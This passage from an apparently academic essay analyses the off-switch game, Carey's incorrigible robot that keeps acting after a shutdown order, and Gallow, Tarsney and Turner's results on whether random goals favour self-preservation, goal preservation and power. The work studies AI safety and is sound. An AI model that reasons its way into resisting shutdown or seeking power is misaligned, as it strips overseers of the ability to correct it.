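Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build on *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what that reward is. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) removes the assumption that the robot's model of the possible rewards is correct.

In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or start on a risky course worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot count the −50 as 54. A faulty robot thinks the risky course is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that course whatever the human recommends. If she tells it to shut down partway through, it carries on, because it thinks carrying on is better in either case.

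The error coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No other case is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem. In the earlier numerical example, a sign error would make the robot think that U is either 2 or 1. It would then value acting at 1.5, the same as deferring to a human who never makes mistakes. The theorem still holds, but the two options are tied, so if the robot thinks there is any chance that the human will wrongly refuse, it will prefer to act. The true values are still 0.5 for acting and 1 for deferring to a rational human. The theorem covers every belief the robot might have, but it compares the options by the robot's own estimates, which may be wrong.

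Carey finds that a shutdown command built into the robot can help. The human orders the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot gains 1 and a faulty one gains 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can, and the expected value then becomes negative again.

### Isolating a mechanism

These variants don't necessarily count against the off-switch game as a model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract game that represents many situations that are more complicated. They deliberately left out many complications but expect the main insight to generalise.

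In *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, Mäki (2009) argues that theoretical models typically use idealisations to isolate something, often a single mechanism. On this view, the off-switch game isolates the benefit of consulting someone who knows more than you do about what she wants. In the numerical example, the human prevents an expected harm of 0.5. When she makes mistakes, this benefit remains but is smaller, and it must be weighed against the good she wrongly prevents. One can therefore accept that uncertainty about a human's preferences gives a robot a reason to defer without accepting that it should always defer. Carey's faulty robot doesn't have even this reason, because it is certain that the action is good.

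Sugden (2009), in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, considers another possibility, that models describe credible imaginary worlds from which we can draw inductive conclusions about the real one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is more cautious. She argues in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* that simple economic models need many structural assumptions to yield interesting conclusions, and that these assumptions make the conclusions hard to apply elsewhere.

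A partial remedy is *robustness analysis*, which involves changing the assumptions one at a time and seeing which conclusions still hold. Sugden objects that this only compares models with one another. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that it tests how reliable our inferences from the assumptions are.

The conclusion that the robot should always defer does not carry over well to other scenarios. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that it can fail if the game is repeated, if the human is not rational or if giving feedback reduces utility. In the numerical example, a reduction of more than 0.5 is enough, or more than 0.01 if the robot is 99% confident that U is 2. Waiting can also be a disadvantage if another robot might act first, and Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether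 the conclusion still holds when there are several agents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that a robot with another way to learn U might disable the switch, learn U and then decide.

Anyone applying a universal theorem therefore has to check which decision problems it covers, as well as which utility functions. The off-switch theorem holds for every value the action might have for the human, but only in a game with these options, this information and this kind of human. Extending it to another class of games requires a new proof, like the one Garber and colleagues give.

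A theorem about one scenario need not hold in a more general model that includes that scenario as a special case. For example, *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a model with many states in which an AI system chooses whether to act or ask. It recovers the off-switch game by assuming, among other things, that the human always oversees the system when asked and that the game then ends. New proofs can probably extend such results only to a limited degree. Neth argues that strong assumptions about AI agents allow interesting guarantees but may not fit many actual agents, while weaker assumptions fit more agents but prove less.

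## What does it mean that most utility functions favour an act?

An act that isn't best under every utility function may still be best under most of them. But "most" is hard to define here. By Gallow's Proposition 1, infinitely many utility functions favour each of two acts with different lotteries, so we can't tell which side is larger by counting. If u favours A over B, then −u, which reverses the sign of every utility, favours B over A, so we can pair every function on one side with exactly one on the other. But pairing is a poor guide to size for infinite collections, since we can also pair every whole number with exactly one even number, even though only some whole numbers are even.

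A claim about most functions therefore needs either a probability distribution over the functions or a way to divide them into finite groups whose members we can count.

### Three definitions

Gallow uses a probability distribution, which represents what an observer believes about an agent's desires. The outcomes are complete ways the world might be, for all the agent can tell. He says that an agent's desires are "sampled randomly" if the distribution meets three conditions:

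- Every outcome has the same average utility, μ.
- Each outcome's utility is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- The utilities are independent, so learning how much the agent values some outcomes reveals nothing about the others.

He also assumes that the utilities vary continuously, so exact ties have probability zero. For example, spinning a separate pointer for each outcome, on a dial marked from 0 to 1, would give utilities that fit these assumptions.

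Turner and colleagues divide the functions into orbits. By their definition, most functions favour A over B if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour A as favour B. Indifferent members aren't counted. An even split in every orbit meets this definition, so to show that A does strictly better, they also prove that the reverse claim fails, meaning that more members favour A than favour B in at least one orbit. The definition needs no probabilities, although they also apply it to an observer's whole probability distribution, by permuting which outcome gets which prospects. Thorstad points out that most later theorems about power-seeking build on their model.

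Turner and colleagues warn that majorities of this kind don't combine, because each may consist of different utility functions. Suppose an agent can choose one prize from any of three boxes, which hold one, two and three prizes, and all six prizes have different utilities. In every orbit, two thirds of the utility functions favour the box of two over the box of one, and three fifths favour the box of three over the box of two. But only one third favour the larger box in both comparisons.

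Tarsney returns to probabilities but assumes less about them than Gallow does. He scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution with these properties:

- Permuting the utilities never changes their probability.
- The distribution excludes no region of utility functions, however small.
- Functions that assign the same utility to every outcome have probability zero, because an agent with such a function has no goals to speak of.

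Tarsney leaves out independence because he wants to assume only what ignorance about an agent's goals clearly justifies. In exchange, he counts something as a general tendency only if it appears under every distribution with the properties he does assume.

Tarsney's definition is closely related to the one that uses orbits. If permutations never change the probability, all members of an orbit are equally likely. So if at least as many members of every orbit favour A as favour B, an agent is at least as likely to favour A as B under each of Tarsney's distributions. Conversely, suppose that more members of some orbit favour B than A, and none is indifferent. By the margin rule, functions close enough to a member of the orbit favour the same act as that member, so under a distribution concentrated near that orbit, an agent is more likely to favour B than A.

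Gallow's definition overlaps with Tarsney's, but neither includes the other. If one outcome's utility can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and another's only from 0.4 to 0.6, Gallow's conditions can hold, but Tarsney's fail because swapping the two outcomes' utilities changes the distribution. If the utilities are independent and all follow the same distribution, with high values rarer than low ones, Tarsney's conditions can hold but Gallow's cannot.

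### Even odds between two acts

Gallow's Proposition 3 states that if an agent's desires are sampled randomly, they are as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. This holds for any two acts, whatever their consequences and whatever the probabilities, in both grand-world and small-world decisions.

Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but there is a shorter argument. Any utility function can be reflected about μ, so that an outcome worth x more than μ becomes worth x less than μ. Expected utilities are averages, so they reflect in the same way, and the better act becomes the worse one. For example, reflecting the first walker's utilities of 10, 5 and 0 about 5 gives 0, 5 and 10. Taking the umbrella is still worth 5, but leaving it is now worth 6 instead of 4.

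The symmetry condition makes each outcome's utility as likely as its reflection. Because the utilities are independent, reflecting all of them at once doesn't change their joint probability either. Each function that favours A therefore has an equally likely reflection that favours B, so a random function is as likely to favour A as B.

The proposition is about acts with fixed lotteries, so it doesn't directly cover a first move such as waiting in the three-prize problem.

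### Three or more acts

An act can have even odds against each of its rivals without having an equal chance of being best overall. The button that delivers one of three prizes at random is an extreme case. It has even odds against each prize separately, but no chance of being better than all three.

The button is part of a small-world decision. In grand-world decisions the effect is weaker but has the same direction, as Gallow shows in Proposition 4. For this result he assumes that the utilities are independent and also that they all come from the same bell curve. Under these assumptions, the less an act "leaves up to chance", the more likely it is to be the agent's best option, other things being equal.

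Gallow measures this by the *magnitude* of the act's probabilities. To calculate it, we square the probability of each outcome, add up the squares and take the square root:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(o)²)

If we treat the probabilities as the coordinates of a point, the magnitude is the distance of that point from the origin. An act with only one possible outcome has magnitude 1, the highest possible. An act with a 90% chance of one outcome and a 10% chance of another has magnitude √0.82, or about 0.91, and an act with an even chance of two outcomes has magnitude of about 0.71.

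Gallow illustrates the proposition with three acts that have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. The following acts produce those figures, as long as no two of them share an outcome:

| | Sum of squares | Magnitude | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome for certain | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| Even chance of two outcomes | 1/2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Even chance of four outcomes | 1/4 | 0.5 | 29% |

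The agent in this example knows its own utilities, and the percentages are probabilities for an observer who doesn't. For the observer, the utility of a single outcome may be very high or very low. The average of four independent utilities is more likely to be middling, because high and low ones tend to cancel out. If σ is the standard deviation of each outcome's utility, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is σ times the magnitude.

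A wider spread makes an act's high expected utilities higher and its low ones lower. The act then beats both rivals more often when its expected utility is above average and less often when it is below. It seldom beat both when below average anyway, so its overall chance of beating both rises. (Gallow's proof leaves out the loss, since it treats every factor in the formula for the act's chance as growing with the magnitude. The factors shrink when the act is below average, but with three or more acts the gains are larger, so the proposition is correct.) With only two acts, the gains and losses are equal, as they must be if Proposition 3 is true.

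The sure outcome also has a 38% chance of being the worst of the three, so the tilt doesn't show that certainty is good for agents in general or that the agent dislikes risk. These agents all maximise expected utility, and the observer knows less about how much they value a sure outcome than about how much they value a mixture.

The even odds in Proposition 3 also mean that no act is more likely than not to be the best, however many acts there are and however little it leaves to chance. To be the best, an act A must beat any particular rival B, and the chance of that is only one half. Gallow accordingly calls an act "convergent" in a weak sense if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts. The sure outcome in the table is convergent in this sense, because its 38% chance of being chosen is more than one third.

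Gallow adds that leaving little to chance has no straightforward connection with staying alive or gathering resources. For instance, an agent that enhances its own intelligence can't foresee what it will choose afterwards, so enhancement may leave more to chance.

Proposition 5 gives a minimum. In a grand-world decision with n acts, an agent whose desires are sampled randomly chooses any given act with probability at least

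1/2^(n−1)

A's minimum chance of beating all its rivals is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. We can prove this by comparing A with its rivals one at a time. By Proposition 3, A has a one-half chance of beating the first. Each win is evidence that A's expected utility is high, so its chance of beating the next rival is at least one half. Multiplying these chances for all n − 1 rivals gives the minimum.

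The argument requires a grand-world decision, where the acts share no outcomes and so their expected utilities are independent. In the small-world decision with the button, the button beats one prize partly because it includes the others, so beating that prize is not good evidence that it will beat the next.

The minimum can't be raised. Suppose one act spreads its probability over so many outcomes that its expected utility is almost certain to be very close to μ, while each of the other n − 1 acts leads to a single outcome. The first act is then best only if all of those single outcomes have utilities below μ, which has a probability of about 1/2^(n−1). With eleven acts, this is less than one in a thousand, compared with 9% if every act were equally likely to be best.

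### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose an agent can choose either prize *a* for sure or a coin toss that gives *b* or *c*. By Gallow's Proposition 3, the odds are even that the sure prize is better. But if one of the three prizes, chosen at random, is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, the sure prize is better only when *a* is the valuable one, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the coin toss is better, because it gives a 50% chance of the valuable prize.

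Now suppose that one prize, chosen at random, is worth 0 and the other two are worth 1. The coin toss is better only if *a* is the worthless prize. Otherwise, *a* gives 1 for certain and the coin toss gives 1 only half the time, so *a* is better two times in three.

Neither distribution changes when we permute the prizes. Both rule out most utility functions, which Tarsney's definition forbids, but we can fix this by adding a 1% chance of drawing the utilities independently and evenly from 0 to 1. The sure prize's chances then change only from 33.3% to 33.5% in one case and from 66.7% to 66.5% in the other.

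Treating all the prizes alike is therefore not enough to make the sure prize and the coin toss equally likely to be better. When *a* has the highest utility, the sure prize is better, and when *a* has the lowest, the coin toss is better. Permutation symmetry makes these two cases equally likely. In the remaining third of cases, *a* has the middle utility, and the sure prize is better if that utility is more than halfway from the lowest to the highest. Gallow's conditions, unlike Tarsney's, imply that this utility is as likely to be above the halfway point as below it.

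Independence is not enough either. Suppose each prize has an independent 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The sure prize is then better 9.9% of the time, the coin toss is better 17.1% of the time, and they tie otherwise. The two percentages differ because the utilities, though independent, are not symmetric about their average of 0.1.

The result varies between orbits in the same way. Of the six permutations of 1, 0.6 and 0, four favour the sure prize, but only two do when 0.4 replaces 0.6. So in Turner and colleagues' sense of "most", it is false that most functions favour the sure prize and also false that most favour the coin toss.

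If all three prizes are on offer for certain and the agent breaks ties at random, each prize has exactly a one-third chance of being chosen under any of Tarsney's distributions. Gallow's three conditions allow *a* any chance from about 1/4 to about 1/2, because they don't require the prizes' utilities to vary equally. If *a* is almost certain to be worth about μ while the others vary widely, it is best only when both of the others fall below μ, which happens about a quarter of the time. If *a* varies widely and the others hardly vary, it is best about half the time. Adding the bell-curve assumption from Proposition 4 makes the prizes interchangeable, so each again has a one-third chance.

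Tarsney describes a decision where the distribution matters even more. The agent must first choose between two powers. The power to remove lets it rule out any one outcome and face an equal chance of each of the others. The power to boost lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If there are three outcomes, removing one gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each, and boosting one gives it a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

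An agent with one outcome worth 1 and two worth 0 gets 1/2 by removing and 3/5 by boosting. An agent with two outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0 gets 1 by removing and 4/5 by boosting. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "hard to please" and the second "easy to please". A hard-to-please agent mainly wants to make its few good outcomes more likely, while an easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid its few bad ones.

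The table gives the chances for both decisions under three distributions, each of which treats the outcomes alike:

| | Sure *a* beats coin toss for *b* or *c* | Removing beats boosting |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One outcome worth 0, the others 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Independent, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last figure holds because removing is better when the middle utility is more than a third of the way from the lowest to the highest. If the utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between the other two.

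Tarsney shows that the same reversal occurs with any number of outcomes from three up. So no ranking of all possible decision trees can guarantee that, under every distribution he considers, an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two trees. To predict the choice in these cases, we need to know more about how the utilities were generated.

### How finely to describe the outcomes

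All three definitions take the list of outcomes as given, but there is usually more than one way to write it. Suppose *a* is a piano, *b* a bicycle and *c* a boat, and the agent may choose any one of them. If utilities are permutation-symmetric and no two are equal, the piano is best with probability 1/3. But the bicycle comes in red or blue, and the agent may choose the colour. If we list the two colours separately, the list has four outcomes, and under the same assumptions the piano is best with probability 1/4.

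The agent and the shop haven't changed, and the piano has become less likely only because we described the bicycle in more detail. If we instead combined the bicycle and the boat into a single outcome, "something to travel in", the piano's chances would rise to 1/2.

This problem affects Gallow's Proposition 4 but not Proposition 3, which gives even odds between any two acts however we divide up their outcomes. One act in the earlier table leads to a single outcome for certain. If we divide that outcome into eight equally likely versions that differ in the weather, the act's magnitude falls from 1 to about 0.35. Its chance of being best falls from 38% to 29%, while the chance for the act with two equally likely outcomes rises to 38%. So whether an act seems to leave much to chance depends on which details we include.

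One could answer that there is a correct list of outcomes, because Gallow's outcomes are complete ways the world might be, and so leaving out the weather was a mistake. That removes the arbitrariness, but it produces an enormous number of outcomes. Many of them are nearly identical, which makes it harder to believe that their utilities are independent.

### Should similar outcomes have similar utilities?

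If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, learning how much an agent wants a red bicycle gives us no evidence about how much it wants a blue one. A natural objection is that similar outcomes usually have similar utilities, so a good distribution should make them correlated.

This would also reduce the effect of listing the bicycle's two colours separately in the piano example. Suppose all the utilities come from the same bell curve and are independent, except that the two bicycles' utilities have a correlation of 0.9. The piano is then best with probability 0.31, not much less than the 1/3 it had when we ignored the colours. As the correlation approaches 1, the effect disappears.

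Dropping independence, as Tarsney does, is not enough to allow for this. If permutations never change the probability, the red bicycle's utility can't be more closely related to the blue bicycle's than to the piano's, because swapping the blue bicycle and the piano would then change the distribution. So the objection also applies to permutation symmetry and to weighting every member of an orbit equally.

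Someone who wants to model complete ignorance could reply that we don't know which similarities matter to the agent. It might care only about colour, in which case a red bicycle has more in common with a red piano than with a blue bicycle. That reply is reasonable for bicycles, but less convincing when two outcomes differ only in the position of one atom.

If each outcome's utility is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that an agent values two given outcomes exactly equally is zero. An agent that only wants paperclips, like the one in Gallow's *Pay for Ignorance*, is indifferent between any two worlds with the same number of them. Most agents whose goals we can state in a sentence are also indifferent between some outcomes. Such goals are possible under Gallow's distribution, but an observer who used it would be certain not to meet an agent with one.

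The propositions are not equally vulnerable to this objection. The argument for even odds between two acts used independence only to show that a whole utility function is as likely as its reflection. A distribution with correlated utilities can have this property too. For example, if the utilities are jointly normal with a common mean, any pattern of correlations leaves the odds even. (It is not enough for each utility to be symmetric by itself. Suppose there is a 3/4 chance that one random prize out of three is worth 1 and the others 0, and a 1/4 chance that all three are worth 1. Each prize is then equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. But *a* for sure beats a coin toss for *b* or *c* a quarter of the time and loses half the time.)

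Proposition 4 needs a new measure of how much an act leaves to chance. When we divided a sure outcome into eight versions, the spread of the act's expected utility fell to 35% of its earlier value. If the utilities of any two versions have a correlation of 0.9, the spread falls only to about 96%. So an act that leads to many outcomes is almost like one with a sure outcome if the outcomes are alike in whatever the agent is likely to care about.

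The minimum in Proposition 5 can disappear. Suppose an agent chooses between a small, a medium and a large house, and the observer thinks the medium house's utility is very close to the average of the other two. If the observer has no idea whether the agent likes large houses, the medium house has even odds of being better than each of the others. But it will almost never be the best of the three, and certainly not a quarter of the time.

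### Where should the probabilities come from?

A more radical objection is that we can learn nothing about agents from a distribution over all possible goals unless we derive it from how those agents come to exist. On this view, "most goals" is at best an arbitrary phrase. For artificial agents, the relevant probabilities would be those with which training produces different goals, and these need not be symmetric or independent.

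The examples with one valuable and one worthless prize partly support this objection. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no obvious reason to expect it to be hard to please rather than easy to please, and the two expectations lead to opposite predictions. Giving them equal weight would restore the even odds between the sure prize and the coin toss, but equal weighting is a further assumption, and it is not clear why an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should have to make it.

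Gallow replied to critics of an early draft that anyone who objects to his distribution should propose another. He had chosen the most natural one he could find because he wanted to give a charitable reading of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom also holds the *orthogonality thesis*, that intelligence places no limits on what an agent wants. Gallow argues that someone who accepts this thesis should not use a distribution that favours some goals over others.

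This is a good reply to anyone who predicts an agent's behaviour from ignorance alone, because such a prediction relies on some distribution, stated or not. If the prediction fails under the most natural distribution, the person making it has to provide a better one. But the reply does not show that real agents' goals follow Gallow's distribution, and Gallow doesn't claim that they do. He grants that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire in the space, and sets the matter aside. Tarsney likewise says he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual AI agents as randomly generated, or nearly so.

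## Do results about whole plans tell us which first move is likely?

Gallow's Proposition 3 gives even odds between any two acts when an agent's desires are sampled randomly. It also covers contingency plans, because an agent that settles on a complete plan at the start is in effect choosing one act with a fixed lottery. But an observer usually wants to predict the agent's first move, and many plans can begin with the same one. Gallow and one of his readers disagreed about whether even odds between plans determine how likely a given first move is.

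### The exchange

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of *Instrumental Divergence* posted on the forum LessWrong, Gallow concluded that an agent with random desires has no better than even odds of making choices that promote its survival, enhance its mind, advance its technology or gather resources. In *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, Gillen objected that this doesn't follow, because none of Gallow's models contains an act like improving technology. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, and no later choices follow a one-off choice.

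Gillen proposed an environment that lasts 1,000,000 time steps, with a list of 1,000 numbers describing the state of the world at each step. The agent can make small edits to these numbers. It can also enhance its cognition to predict the effects of its acts more precisely, improve its technology to make larger or different kinds of edits, or gather resources to use later for more control. The agent's utility function assigns a value to every possible history of the 1,000 numbers. Gillen suggested drawing this function from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Gillen thought it was clear that most of these agents would improve their position early and use the extra power later.

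Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every model, not about a particular one. He was "not at all confident" about what would happen in Gillen's environment, but he was confident that any two contingency plans have even odds against each other. He also saw two opposing tendencies. More plans begin with a move that opens up later choices, which makes that move more likely, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely to be best. He wrote that he had "no idea" which tendency would be stronger in Gillen's environment.

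Gillen's second comment accepted the theorem but questioned its relevance. A random agent is as likely to prefer a plan of a million small edits as a plan that improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger edits. But almost all agents could have a best plan that begins by improving technology, because each agent's best plan might follow that step with different edits. Gillen therefore suggested applying Gallow's test for convergence, a better than 1/n chance, to the n possible first moves instead of to whole plans.

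### Even odds between plans, uneven odds between moves

The three-prize problem shows that Gillen is right about the logic. The agent's three plans are to take *a*, to wait and choose *b*, and to wait and choose *c*. If the utilities are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the six possible rankings of the prizes are equally likely. Each plan beats any given other plan in three of the six rankings. But *a* ranks first in only two, so the best plan begins with waiting in the other four, or two-thirds of the time.

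We can see where the difference comes from by pairing each ranking with its reverse, as in the proof of Proposition 3:

| Ranking, best first | First move | Reversed ranking | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | take *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* | wait |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | take *a* | *b*, *c*, *a* | wait |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | wait | *c*, *a*, *b* | wait |

Reversing a ranking always reverses the agent's preference between two plans, so each plan must be equally likely to be preferred over the other. But the first move can stay the same. In the last row, both agents wait, one so it can choose *b* and the other so it can choose *c*.

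Gallow makes much the same point himself. In his problem "Take or Wait?", a new prize arrives each day, and the agent either takes it, which ends the problem, or waits. He observes that only one plan takes the first prize, so with many prizes the agent is very likely to wait on the first day. If there are n prizes and their utilities are independent and identically distributed, the agent waits at first with probability

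(n − 1)/n

With ten prizes, this probability is 90%. Each complete plan, including holding out for the last prize, still has only a 10% chance of being best.

Any distribution that treats the prizes alike and rules out ties gives this figure, even without independence. The figure also holds for Tarsney's randomly generated utility functions if the agent breaks ties at random. Gallow's three conditions alone don't determine the figure, but they do imply that no act has more than a 50% chance of being best, so the agent is always at least as likely to wait as to take the first prize.

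The same distinction applies to Gallow's answer to another reader, who asked whether almost every goal would give an agent a reason to preserve itself. Gallow replied that any plan that includes self-preservation has even odds of being better than any other plan. Suppose an agent has 100 plans that are equally likely to be best. If it preserves itself in 99 of them, the probability that it will preserve itself is 99%. If it does so in only one, the probability is 1%. Gallow's statement is true of every pair of plans in both cases.

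### Resolute and sophisticated agents

To predict an agent's first move, we also have to know whether the agent is resolute, meaning it will stick to its original plan, or sophisticated, meaning it takes into account what it will want later.

Gallow finds that resolute and sophisticated agents are both biased towards later choices, but for different reasons. A resolute agent is likely to wait because most plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best later prize. The first prize is as likely as not to be better than any given later prize, but much less likely to be better than all of them.

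Gallow sees no reason to expect the two tilts to be equally strong. In "Take or Wait?" they are equal, since both agents end up with their favourite prize. More generally, a resolute and a sophisticated agent with the same utilities always do equally well in a decision tree if they maximise expected utility, update by conditioning, keep the same utilities throughout, and make choices that are not evidence about anything those choices don't cause. Under those conditions, the later part of the best plan is still best when the time comes to carry it out. The two agents do not do equally well in *Pay for Ignorance* because it breaks the last condition.

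A change of tastes can separate them too. Suppose that waiting will make the agent in the three-prize problem want *c* most. A resolute agent ignores its new tastes and follows its original plan, so it waits two times in three. A sophisticated agent knows that waiting will lead to *c*, so it waits only if it now prefers *c* to *a*, which happens half the time. Waiting leaves the same two prizes available in both cases, but the sophisticated agent can't count on getting the one it currently prefers.

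### Keeping or changing one's desires

Nick Bostrom lists things that agents with many different goals would pursue, and one of them is preserving those goals. Gallow thinks this is the most plausible item on the list, and he illustrates it with a small decision tree. An agent will soon choose between prizes *a* and *b*. Before that, it can keep its present desires or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*.

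If the agent cares only about which prize it gets, changing its desires is never strictly better than keeping them. Half the time it prefers *a*, and then it doesn't mind whether its desires change. The other half, it prefers *b* and should keep its desires so that it will choose *b*.

An agent might also care about the change itself, so Gallow considers the grand-world version. Three outcomes matter here:

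- keep the old desires and get *a*
- keep the old desires and get *b*
- change desires and get *a*

Getting *b* after the change is also conceivable, but an agent with the new desires wouldn't choose it. If the agent keeps its desires, it can choose whichever of the first two outcomes it likes more. If it changes them, it gets the third. This has the same structure as the three-prize problem, with changing desires in place of taking *a*. Gallow says only that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the three utilities are independent and identically distributed, the probability is two thirds.

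That figure assumes that "keep and get *a*" is no more similar to "change and get *a*" than to "keep and get *b*". If the agent cares far more about which prize it gets than about whether its desires change, the two outcomes with *a* are worth nearly the same to it. It then keeps its desires whenever it prefers *b* and about half the time when it prefers *a*, which is about three quarters of the time overall. If it cares far more about whether its desires change, the choice between prizes is worth very little to it, and it keeps its desires about half the time.

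The tilt also depends on the agent being sophisticated. A resolute agent could change its desires and still carry out a plan to choose *b*. It would have four outcomes to pick from, two where it keeps its desires and two where it changes them, so it would keep them only half the time.

Gallow gives counterexamples to the claim that every decision favours keeping one's desires. In one, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. The agent could never press the left button if it insisted on keeping its desires, so it does better to let them change.

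He also points out to a reader that an agent that dies has neither kept its desires nor had them changed. He found a tendency to avoid changes of desire, which does not directly support a tendency to stay alive.

### Why more choices need not mean survival

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that the tilt towards later choices doesn't provide that support, even though a dead agent makes no choices. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again.

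Only one plan takes the safe option immediately. All the others begin by playing, since playing is the only way to reach the later choices. Gallow imagines a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. If the game allows at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, so this agent plays the first round with probability 10/11. Its chance of surviving is only about 47%, although it could have survived for certain.

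The figures are less extreme if we draw the utilities at random instead of making the plans equally likely. Suppose each way the game can end, such as dying in round two or stopping safely after round three, gets a utility drawn independently from the same bell curve. If the game allows only one round, the probability of playing is 50%, as Proposition 3 requires. It rises to 64% with two possible rounds and approaches about 75% with no limit on the number of rounds. It stays well below 100% because plans with more rounds leave more to chance, and later rounds matter less to an agent that may not reach them.

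(Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option. This is true by comparison with his agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. But a resolute agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility would make the same first move as a sophisticated one, because this game meets all the conditions under which the two agree.)

Gallow's utility functions apply to whole histories of the world, including those in which the agent dies early, and he sees no reason why an agent couldn't prefer some of those. A random utility function is as likely to rank dying in round one above stopping safely as below it, so an agent might risk its life for the sake of more choices. If we knew that the agent cared only about surviving, we could be sure that it would take the safe option, but we would be relying on knowledge of its goals.

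### What would happen in Gillen's environment?

Both of Gallow's opposing tendencies appear in simple cases. Suppose an agent can take a sure prize now or wait and choose between two other options, and all the possible prizes have independent utilities from the same bell curve. If both later options are sure prizes, the agent waits 67% of the time. If each is a gamble between two equally likely prizes, it waits 63% of the time, and if each gamble has four equally likely prizes, it waits 60% of the time. Leaving more to chance weakens the tilt towards waiting but can't reverse it here, because the sure prize never has more than a 50% chance of being better than a single gamble, let alone both.

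When some outcomes are uncertain and both first moves leave a choice, the move that leaves fewer options can be better more often. Suppose one move leads to a choice between two sure prizes and the other to a choice among a thousand gambles. If each gamble spreads its probability over enough outcomes, all thousand will have expected utilities very close to the average. The move to the sure prizes is then better unless both prizes are below average, so it is better three times in four, even though far more plans begin with the other move.

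Gillen tried to remove both tendencies from the proposed environment. In the simplified version, everything is deterministic, and the agent has the same number of actions whether or not it has improved its technology. Each edit moves one of the 1,000 numbers up or down, by 0.01 before the improvement and by 0.1 after it. Gillen thought this made the larger edits' advantage clear, but acknowledged that the result depends "a little" on the distribution over desires.

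The probability of a given first move depends a great deal on the distribution over utility functions. The agent begins with 2,001 possible actions: two edits for each of the 1,000 numbers, plus improving technology. Suppose the utility of each possible history is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each first action leads to the same number of histories, so each has the same chance of leading to the best one. The probability that improving technology is the best first move is therefore only 1/2,001. Larger edits lead to different histories, but those histories are no more likely to be good.

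Suppose the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers at the end, with random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive. The agent should pick the number with the largest weight, ignoring sign, and push it as far as possible in the direction it prefers. It can move that number by 10,000 with a million small edits, or by 99,999.9 if it improves its technology first. Improving technology is therefore the best first move unless all the weights are zero. If the signs of the weights are reversed, the agent pushes the other way but still improves its technology first. Yet for any two complete plans with different results, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, as Gallow says.

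The crucial difference is whether similar histories have similar utilities. If they do, the best of a set of dissimilar histories is likely to be better than the best of an equally large set of similar ones. Suppose two plans begin with each of two first moves, and all four utilities come from the same bell curve. If the utilities of the two plans that begin with one move have a correlation of 0.9 and all the others are independent, the best plan begins with the other move about 62% of the time. Gaussian processes usually include such correlations, whereas Gallow's third condition rules them out. Someone who rejects that condition because similar outcomes tend to have similar utilities therefore has a reason to expect the result that Gillen predicted.

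These calculations cover only the simplified version, and the weighted sum is an especially favourable case. Gillen's original proposal also includes resources and an agent whose limited intelligence can grow. He gave no proof or simulation of it, so it was reasonable for Gallow to say he didn't know the answer. Gallow's theorem about pairs of plans is correct, but Gillen is right that it doesn't settle how often the best plan begins with a particular move. Thorstad takes Gallow to have shown that arguments for problematic power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what agents are like and what motivates them. One such assumption in Gillen's environment is how similar the utilities of similar histories are, and changing it can raise the probability of improving technology first from 1 in 2,001 to near certainty.

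## Do most utility functions favour gaining power?

Gillen's prediction that most agents would improve their technology first is one case of a broader thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012. He held that achieving certain intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The intermediate goals usually proposed include staying alive, keeping one's final goals, and acquiring resources and information. Bostrom said little about power itself, but Tarsney points out that most of these are ways of getting it.

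To test the thesis mathematically, we need a definition of power that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Turner and colleagues measure power with a number, while Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that an agent could bring about.

### Power as average optimal value

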